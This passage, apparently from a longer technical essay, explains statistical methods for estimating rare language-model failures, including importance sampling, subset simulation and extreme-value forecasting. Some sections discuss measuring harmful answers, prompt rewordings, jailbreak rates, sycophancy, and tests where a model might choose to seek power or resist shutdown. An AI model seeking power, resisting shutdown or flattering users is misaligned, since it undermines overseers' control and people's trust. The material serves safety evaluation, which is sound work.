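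Severity scales also measure different things. *ERRORQUAKE* reserves the top of its scale for fabrication, so an invented novel could score 4 while an overdose of a real medicine scored 2 or 3. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of software that reads printed text, rates an error as worse the harder it is for a reader to notice and repair. Automated graders can also disagree with people about which errors are worse. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's ratings of errors in colour and in age were about 20 points apart, while GPT-4o's were about 2 points apart. Detoxify gave nearly identical scores to a violent threat in a story and a football fan's profane complaint about losing.

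Even a scale of medical harm doesn't measure what happens to patients. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. If the doctor would have ordered the test anyway, the omission doesn't harm the patient. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, so a patient with no other source of advice might be better off with even the worst system.

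## How does importance sampling measure rare failures?

When severe errors are rare, a random test sample often contains none, so counting them doesn't show how often they occur. Importance sampling makes these errors more frequent in the test and then corrects the estimate for the change. Physicists used an early version around 1950 to estimate how often nuclear particles penetrate a shield.

### The cost of plain sampling

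Let p be the failure probability for some reference distribution, such as all the prompts that a chatbot receives in a month. In plain sampling, a tester draws n cases from that population and reports the share that failed. The variance of this share is p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures in the test, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p tests. If p is one in 10,000, that means a million tests. Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo* that if p is one in a billion, it means 100 billion.

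### Reweighting

Let r(x) be the probability of case x under the reference distribution, and let L(x) be 1 if the case fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the total probability of the cases that fail:

p = Σ r(x)L(x)

The tester now draws cases from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal distribution, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

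p = Σ q(x) · L(x) · r(x)/q(x)

This is the average of L(x)·r(x)/q(x) over cases drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n cases from q and use

estimate of p = (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio r(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. If the proposal draws a case 500 times as often as it really occurs, a failure on that case counts as 1/500 of a failure. (These weights only undo the change in sampling and are separate from any weighting by stakes.)

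Dividing by q(x) is valid only if q(x) is above zero for every case that can occur and fail. If the proposal gives some of these failures zero probability, the sum omits them, and the estimate settles below p however many cases the tester draws.

A proposal that meets this condition can still be very inefficient. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (Σ r(x)²L(x)/q(x) − p²)

which becomes large if q(x) is tiny for some failure that is fairly common in reality. The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its real frequency, so that q(x) = r(x)L(x)/p. Every case then fails and has a weight of exactly p, and a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains the unknown p, but testers can try to get close to it.

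Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that correspond to the two ways of falling short of the ideal. If s is the share of the proposal's cases that fail, the squared relative error is

(1/n) · [(1 − s)/s + χ²/s]

The first part shrinks as failures become more common in the test. The χ² in the second part measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the real mix, and it is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor.

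The second part can easily dominate. Suppose two forms of failure are equally common in reality, and half of the cases drawn from the proposal fail. If the proposal also produces both forms equally often, 100 draws give a relative error of 10%. If instead 99% of its failures take one form, χ² is about 24 and the same precision requires about 5,000 draws.

### A worked example

Suppose one type of input makes up 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic. The chatbot fails on 10% of these inputs and never on anything else, so its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. With 10,000 tests, plain sampling would find one failure on average, but it would have a 37% chance of finding none. The estimated failure rate would have a relative error of about 100%.

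Suppose the tester suspects the risky type and draws half of the 10,000 tests from it. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 500 of the 5,000 risky tests fail, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. About 5% of all tests fail, and the failures all have the same weight, so the relative error is √(0.95/(0.05 × 10,000)), or about 4.4%. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million tests to get the same relative error.

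| Share of tests on the risky type | Expected failures | Weight of each failure | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.002 | 4.4% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.0% |

The last row looks best only because nothing else fails in the example. Suppose instead that the chatbot also fails on one in 10,000 of its other inputs, so the true failure probability is about two in 10,000. A tester who draws only risky inputs will never discover the other failures. A tester who splits the tests evenly has a 61% chance of missing them too, and would then report one in 10,000 with an apparent relative error of 4.4%. The tester has a 39% chance of finding at least one. Each failure on an ordinary input has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a risky one, so a single such failure triples the estimate. The actual relative error is about 71%,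 the same as for plain sampling.

The estimate also depends on the risky type's share of traffic. If the true share is 0.2%, the tester's weights and estimate are both half as large as they should be, and running more tests won't correct this.

### Rare inputs

In these formulas, x can be a prompt or an output. To measure failures on rare inputs, a tester has to draw unusual prompts more often. To measure rare failures on an ordinary prompt, the tester has to make unusual answers to that prompt more likely.

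Research on language models began with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight simple distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token next. The models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

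To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually never produce the target token. Two versions of importance sampling did better than two methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity on ordinary inputs.

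Importance sampling only works if the tester can find inputs that cause the rare event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output would take far too much computation, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. If the bits are treated as random, it is one in 2²⁵⁶. Ordinary models can pose a similar problem. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets, so it estimates their probability as zero.

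Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999%, moved to larger models and complete answers. They turned school maths problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. In one template, the problem is to find the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length. Each template had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the reference distribution. The model answered each version several times, and the version counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

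To choose the proposal, they used the cross-entropy method, which uses the failures found so far to decide what to test next:

1. Give every value of every blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of versions, run the model on them and keep the failures. If there are none, draw another batch from the same distribution.
3. Calculate each value's share of the failures, with each failure multiplied by its importance weight.
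4. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after ten rounds.
6. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that between 10% and 50% of draws come from the original.
7. Draw versions from this mixture and calculate the reweighted estimate.

Without the weights in step 3, a value could look prone to failure just because the tester had drawn it often. If a value appears in 10% of all versions but in 80% of the failures, its probability in the proposal would rise from 10% to about 17% after one round and 56% after ten.

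The mixture in step 6 prevents enormous weights. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, q(x) is at least r(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10. Owen calls this a defensive mixture. In the worked example, the tests on ordinary inputs limit the weights to about 2 in the same way.

The cross-entropy method suited these problems because the failures were highly concentrated. On a template about juggling balls, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, had 82% of its failures when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one version, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its errors on a recipe template when the ratio of sugar to water ended in one cup of water, because it wrongly converted the cup into teaspoons. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on one template involved an area of 35, and the model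 repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

On that last template, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer tests than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval, by far the largest reduction. Across the 17 combinations of model and template that Kim and colleagues tested with their largest number of votes, importance sampling with a 10% defensive mixture reduced the number of tests by a median factor of about 4.6, and in one case there was no reduction.

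The savings also depended heavily on voting. On the template with the 156-fold saving, the saving fell to 2.75-fold with eight votes and 1.06-fold with four. Voting removes random errors and leaves consistent ones, which are easier to target. But most people ask a chatbot a question once rather than taking a vote over 16 answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting, or for a model whose errors are spread widely.

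The estimates revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On the fish template, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%. Both were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often. A plain test of 1,000 versions would have a 42% chance of finding no failures in either model.

Plain sampling could also detect a difference of this size, because about 27,000 versions per model would put the two rates two standard errors apart. The template is useful mainly for checking the method, because Kim and colleagues could run all the versions and compare the estimates with the true rates.

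### Rare outputs from one prompt

Asking the same question thousands of times can reveal failures that a single answer doesn't. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 18%.

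Repeated sampling could also change which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each.

The grader was another language model, and its errors could account for some of these results. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag. The result for Olmo suggests that false flags were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But reweighting can't remove these errors, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, whether or not the flags are right.

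To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples, the paper samples from a proposal, a version of the model altered to fail more often. For each answer from the altered model, the tester calculates how probable that exact answer is under the original model and under the altered one. The ratio of the two is the answer's importance weight. This method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain sampling to give similar estimates. With 500 samples, the paper estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000, while plain sampling with the same number would find no failures 95% of the time.

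At that level, the comparison is less reliable than it sounds. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which contain only one failure on average if the true probability is one in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests whose reference value was zero. About 37% of requests with a true probability of one in 10,000 would drop out, and the reference values for the rest would be 58% too high on average. The method could be accurate at that level, but this experiment can't establish that very precisely.

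The same approach worked for faults that can appear in answers to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size on 20 leading questions designed to elicit sycophancy and 20 to elicit made-up information. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Small changes in a prompt's wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In the paper, another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates readily produced harmful answers. The very low estimates are harder to check and could be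 too low if the altered model rarely produced the kinds of harmful answer that the original model would give.

The failure probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails when many people ask the same thing in their own words. If one wording in 25 has a 19% chance of a harmful answer and the others have almost none, the average is about 0.8%, nearly all of it from that one wording. A tester who tried only a few wordings would probably miss it. Measuring rare outputs precisely doesn't make up for neglecting rare inputs, or vice versa.

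Yang and colleagues have since measured much rarer outputs, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested more than 300 harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular token, in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They chose events whose true probabilities they could work out independently. For the token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after counting the computation needed to create the proposal.

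The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether one model fails twice as often as another.

### Missed failures

The most dangerous mistake is to miss a whole group of failures, because the estimate can still look very precise. Owen gives an example with two independent random quantities, where a failure occurs if either exceeds a limit. In his simulation, the cross-entropy method came to concentrate on one of the two, because each round produced more failures of the kind already found and the next round then focused on them further. The final estimate was about half the true probability.

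*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in a small model that writes children's stories. A story counted as a failure if a classifier gave it a toxicity score of at least 5. Two methods with proposals designed for that threshold estimated the failure probability to within 8%. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples, the two estimates were 58% and 61% below the true probability of 2.9 in 10,000. The proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones.

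This matters because developers change their definitions of harm. A tester who has kept only samples from a specialised proposal may need to start again when a policy changes. Samples from the original model stay valid under any definition, and Liu and colleagues' method uses this by drawing from the original model in steps.

Importance sampling is also more reliable when failures look alike. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied models trained to write secure code. In its main example, a program must check whether a user's secret token is correct. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so the time it takes can reveal how much of a guess was right. The model failed if it wrote an ordinary comparison instead of a safer one.

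When the model wrote only one short expression, its failures took a single form, and reweighting was more accurate than extrapolating from a less heavily altered model. When it wrote whole functions, the failures took several forms, and the altered model didn't always produce all of them. Reweighting then gave estimates that were far off in some cases, and extrapolation worked better.

### Enormous weights

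A proposal that covers all the failures can still be useless if a few cases have enormous weights. Owen illustrates this with a simulated software project of ten tasks, each taking a random amount of time. The project takes about 18 days on average, and the goal is to estimate how often it takes more than 70. This happened twice in 10,000 plain simulations.

Owen first tried a proposal that made every task four times as long on average. Long projects became common, but one simulation out of 10,000 had 43% of the total weight. Testers often summarise this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a case's weight. It equals the number of cases if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single case has all the weight. Here it was 4.9, so the 10,000 simulations were about as informative as five equally weighted ones. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determined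 when the project would finish. With 200,000 simulations, this gave an estimated probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1% and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

Language models are especially prone to this problem because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model gives each token a probability only 5% lower than the original model does, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 28,500.

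Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, the method needs about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over cases from the original distribution. If every token adds 0.05 to D, answers of 200 tokens need about 22,000 samples and answers of 400 tokens need about 485 million. An altered model designed for one kind of failure can need far fewer samples, but it has to keep the weights of the failing answers similar, so it should differ from the original as little as possible while still failing often.

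A tester can check the weights for signs that the estimate is wrong, but weights that look normal don't prove it is right. As Yang and colleagues point out, the failures with the largest weights are the ones the proposal is least likely to draw. Until one is drawn, the observed weights can all be similar and the effective sample size high. Repeating the estimate with a very different proposal is a better check, though both proposals could miss the same failures.

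Liu and colleagues also tested the method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. The true probabilities, between 0.25% and 3.8%, were high enough that even a single run of plain sampling with 1,024 samples would typically have been off by only 19%, 16% and 62%, respectively.

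The altered model was meant to give harmful answers more often than the original model, but in the first two categories it gave them less often. A better proposal might have done much better, and importance sampling helps less when a failure is as common as one in 40 attempts, so the result doesn't show that the method is generally worse than plain sampling. It does show that a tester should check whether the proposal has made failures more common.

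### Who can use it?

Reweighting outputs requires the exact probability of each answer under both the original and the altered model. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens from two versions of the model. Developers have this information about their own models, and anyone can get it for an open-weight model. An outside tester who can only send prompts to a closed model and read its answers usually can't use either method.

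Importance sampling over inputs can need much less access to the model. Kim and colleagues only had to know whether each answer was right and how probable each input was, so they could include Gemini, a closed model. They knew the input probabilities because they had created the templates themselves.

Real traffic has no such formula, so nobody can calculate the exact probability that a user will type a particular paragraph. A tester can instead sort prompts into types, as in the worked example, and measure each type's share of traffic. This requires a large sample of real conversations, which the developer has but outsiders usually don't. The types must also be easy to recognise before the model answers, because the tester uses them to decide which prompts to draw.

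### The difference from red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or other models, for ways to make a model fail. Like importance sampling, it concentrates on cases where failure is likely. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become a method of importance sampling if the tester can calculate the importance weights. Without the weights, a red team can report which failures it found, but not how common they are in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* also distinguishes finding where and how a model fails from measuring the probability that it does.

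Suppose a red team tried 5,000 inputs of the risky type in the worked example and found 500 failures. The model fails on one input in 10,000 if that type makes up 0.1% of traffic and on one in 100 if it makes up 10%, but the red team's report would be the same either way.

Finding a failure is sometimes useful even without an estimate of its probability. A developer who learns that a model miscalculates 2/7 of a number can add such problems to its training without knowing how often users ask about sevenths. The probability matters when the developer has to decide which of many failures to fix first, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

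Neither approach replaces the other when people are trying to make the model fail. Attackers don't choose prompts at random from ordinary traffic, so they may easily produce a failure that has a tiny probability under the reference distribution. Wu and Hilton give this as a main reason to care about very rare inputs, which can become much more common after release. If a prompt that exploits the chatbot's weakness spreads online, the risky type might grow from 0.1% to 10% of traffic. As long as the new inputs fail as often as the old ones, the failure probability would then rise a hundredfold, although the model is the same. A tester who kept the original 10,000 results could calculate the new probability without running more tests, by changing the weight of each failure from 0.002 to 0.2.

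## What can a test say about failures too rare to appear in it?

Importance sampling works only if the tester can make failures happen. Often a model passes every test and nobody knows where its failures are. A clean result still limits how common they can be, and a tester can sometimes learn more by measuring how close the model came to failing.

### The rule of three

If a model's failure probability is p, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n·log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

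upper bound ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because some were claiming no complications from keyhole operations. The rule is a good approximation when n is above 30.

A run of 1,000 tests without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure probability of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion outputs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. Kim and colleagues found no failures in 100,000 tests for nine of their combinations of model and maths template. If we treat those tests as a random sample, the bound is 3 in 100,000. That is too high to establish the 99.999% reliability in their title, because a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests.

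The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that never fails will always produce 1,000 outputs without a failure, but a model that fails once in 2,000 outputs on average will also do so 61% of the time. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2026), regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to estimate the frequency of side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are. In trials with 1,000 patients, a side effect that no patient had would get a frequency of 3 in 1,000, while one that a single patient had would get 1 in 1,000.

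The tests must also be independent. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 20 questions with 50 wordings each, and whether the model fails depends only on the question. The tester then has only 20 independent tests, so the bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. The bound also doubles if the grader overlooks half of all failures.

The rule of three counts a response that almost failed the same as one that was nowhere near failing. The methods below use a score for how close each response came to failure.

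### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Let F be the failure, and let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be milder and milder versions of it in reverse order, so that F₁ is the mildest and every case of F is also a case of the other three. Then

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · P(F₃ given F₂) · P(F given F₃).

If each of the four factors is 10%, the failure probability is one in 10,000. In 1,000 test cases for each factor, the event being measured will occur about 100 times, which gives each estimate a relative error of about 9.5%. If the errors are independent, the relative error of the product is about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 tests to do as well.

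After the first step, the tester needs 1,000 random cases of F₁ to see how many are also cases of F₂, but the first 1,000 tests produce only about 100. Subset simulation makes more by changing each of these slightly at random and keeping the results that are still in F₁. The new cases resemble the ones they came from, so the real error is larger than 19%.

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies this to chatbots. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read the responses:

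1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, usually smaller model, and these tokens form a prompt.
2. Create 1,000 prompts this way, give them to the model under test and score its responses.
3. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
4. Slightly change the random numbers behind each of these prompts. If the new response still reaches the threshold, move to the new prompt, and otherwise count the old one again. Do this nine times for each prompt, which brings the total back to 1,000. (A further rule rejects some changes, so that prompts keep their original relative probabilities.)
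5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target score. Multiply that share by 0.1 for each round completed.

If at least 20 of the first 200 responses reach the target, the procedure stops there and reports their share.

The paper measures two behaviours that waste computing time, excessive length and repetition. The target for length is 20,000 tokens, and the target for repetition is a score of 0.99. The repetition score is 1 minus the product of the proportions of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences in the response that are distinct. If each proportion is a fifth, the score is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, which is just over the target.

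For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds for length were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set of 1,000 prompts, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one that long.

| Model under test | At least 20,000 tokens | Extreme repetition |
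|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 1.3% | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 0.03% | not tested |

The same second model, Qwen3-0.6B, created the prompts for all these results. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. Claude's figure is low partly because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts. If blocked prompts never lead to long responses, the rate among the rest was about 0.12%.

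### An artificial prompt distribution

The percentages in the table are so high because the prompts are gibberish, made of short strings of characters from several writing systems with no clear request. One DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens. Hardly any real users send such prompts, and the paper states that its probabilities do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in use.

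These rates also depend on which model supplies the vocabulary. When Qwen3-0.6B supplied it, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of extreme repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%. When Qwen2.5-0.5B supplied it, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference. Prompt length can matter as much. For Qwen3-14B with prompts from its own vocabulary, the estimated rate of extreme repetition was 0.04% with 40-token prompts and 1.2% with 80-token ones. A developer could still use RARETRAP to compare two versions of a model on the same prompt distribution, such as to check whether a fix has made endless responses rarer.

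The estimates seem reasonably accurate where the paper could check them against plain sampling. In all four comparisons, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. The paper makes no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Single runs are noisier. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.39% in one run, but the estimated chance of reaching 32,768 was 0.76% in another. For any one prompt distribution, reaching 32,768 tokens can't be more likely than reaching 20,000. Either the discrepancy is due to chance or the two runs drew different formulas for making prompts.

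Tied scores cause another problem, because the arithmetic assumes that exactly a tenth of the responses reach each threshold. In one run, two successive thresholds were both 275 tokens. Multiplying by 0.1 for a round that did not raise the threshold would make the estimate too low.

*SCARCE* (2026) applies subset simulation to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. It estimates how likely a jailbreak is across a population of users, given an explicit assumption about the threat those users pose. This estimate is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it is only as realistic as the assumed population.

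### Sampling whole answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and searched for unusual answers, whereas RARETRAP searches for unusual prompts. They used transition path sampling, which physicists and chemists developed to study rare changes in molecules, and treated the sequence of tokens in an answer as the path.

The procedure starts with a complete answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new answer replaces the old one if it scores higher. If it scores lower, it still replaces the old one some of the time, but less often the bigger the drop. For example, if each extra point doubles an answer's weight, the procedure accepts a drop of two points a quarter of the time. After many steps, most answers have high scores, but the model could still have written any of them by itself.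 Dorman and colleagues gradually strengthened the preference for extreme scores, added some ordinary samples, then reweighted all the samples to recover the original probabilities.

They tested TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it would write something very hard to read. Their score was a standard readability index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

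A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. Dorman and colleagues also generated 4.2 million ordinary stories for comparison. With about the same number of tokens, path sampling could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. But its estimates of the smallest probabilities were rough. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude.

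The stories the index rated hardest to read were not sophisticated. In one, the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times in a rhinoceros's name, which the index counted as one very long word. A search for extreme scores will also find answers whose scores are extreme only because the measure is flawed, so someone has to read the answers before concluding that the model has the fault being measured.

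Each readability or probability measurement took about 400 million tokens, roughly what Google's Gemini processed per second in 2025. That is little compute for a single prompt, but repeating the measurement for a million prompts would take all of Gemini's capacity for about twelve days.

Subset simulation and path sampling both need a score that rises gradually towards failure. If an answer is either a full set of dangerous instructions or a plain refusal, most changes don't affect the score, so the search can't use it to get closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest finding a smoother measure that correlates with the failure. Both methods also cause failures deliberately. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, as it could be for an agent with access to real systems.

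### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures without causing them. Queries that a model always refuses in a test can still have very different failure probabilities. If the highest failure probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, a small test can show roughly how high they will get in a large deployment.

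For each test query, Jones and colleagues measured the failure probability p, which they call the elicitation probability, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. It has no upper or lower limit, so a forecast on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

They then took the ten highest scores. For each one, let S be the share of queries that score higher, which is about 1% for the tenth highest of 1,000. They fitted a straight line to these ten points,

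log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries have higher scores. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, since it is what a tail index ξ of 0 implies. But it also allows other shapes, and the main support for this one is that it often fitted the data.

To forecast for n queries, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ + b. Since log(1/n) is −log n, this gives

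Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The last line of the paper's derivation has log n − b instead of the log n + b used here, apparently because of a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum's version has the plus sign.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries and fits a line on which one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. Then a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5, and the forecasts are as follows:

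| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 16% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6%.

Jones and colleagues used the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest failure probability among n queries, as in the table.
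- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so about one query in 2.6 million has a failure probability above 10%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and it can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a failure probability of one in 100,000, it is 63%.

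### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities.

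The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The baseline did worse because most of its data came from ordinary queries, which contain little information about the extreme ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because a developer might rely on one when deciding to release a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way to compare estimation methods. The comparison can penalise underestimates more heavily, and it still works when a method's estimate is zero.

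The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of those errors probably mattered little, because the probabilities were tiny. The average error was always below two percentage points.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would make the answer useful to someone with bad intentions. In some cases, no test query had a failure probability above 50% but a later query did. The forecasts correctly predicted a probability above 50% in three quarters of these cases and would have given false reassurance in the rest.

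They also tested ordinary instructions instead of attacks. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or resist being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose that option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But the baseline did about as well when they averaged over ten questions at a time. A model may also behave differently as an agent than it does on multiple-choice questions.

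None of these forecasts went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line to a million times the size of the test. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that methods of this kind use only a few of the largest observations, so a test of 1,000 queries here contributes ten points. Small changes in those points can change the forecast a lot. In the worked example, if the failure probability exceeded by one query in 1,000 were 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%.

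Measuring each query's failure probability may also take hundreds of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number needed by reweighting answers from an altered model, and uses the results to forecast harm on unseen queries.

### Do the tested queries resemble future ones?

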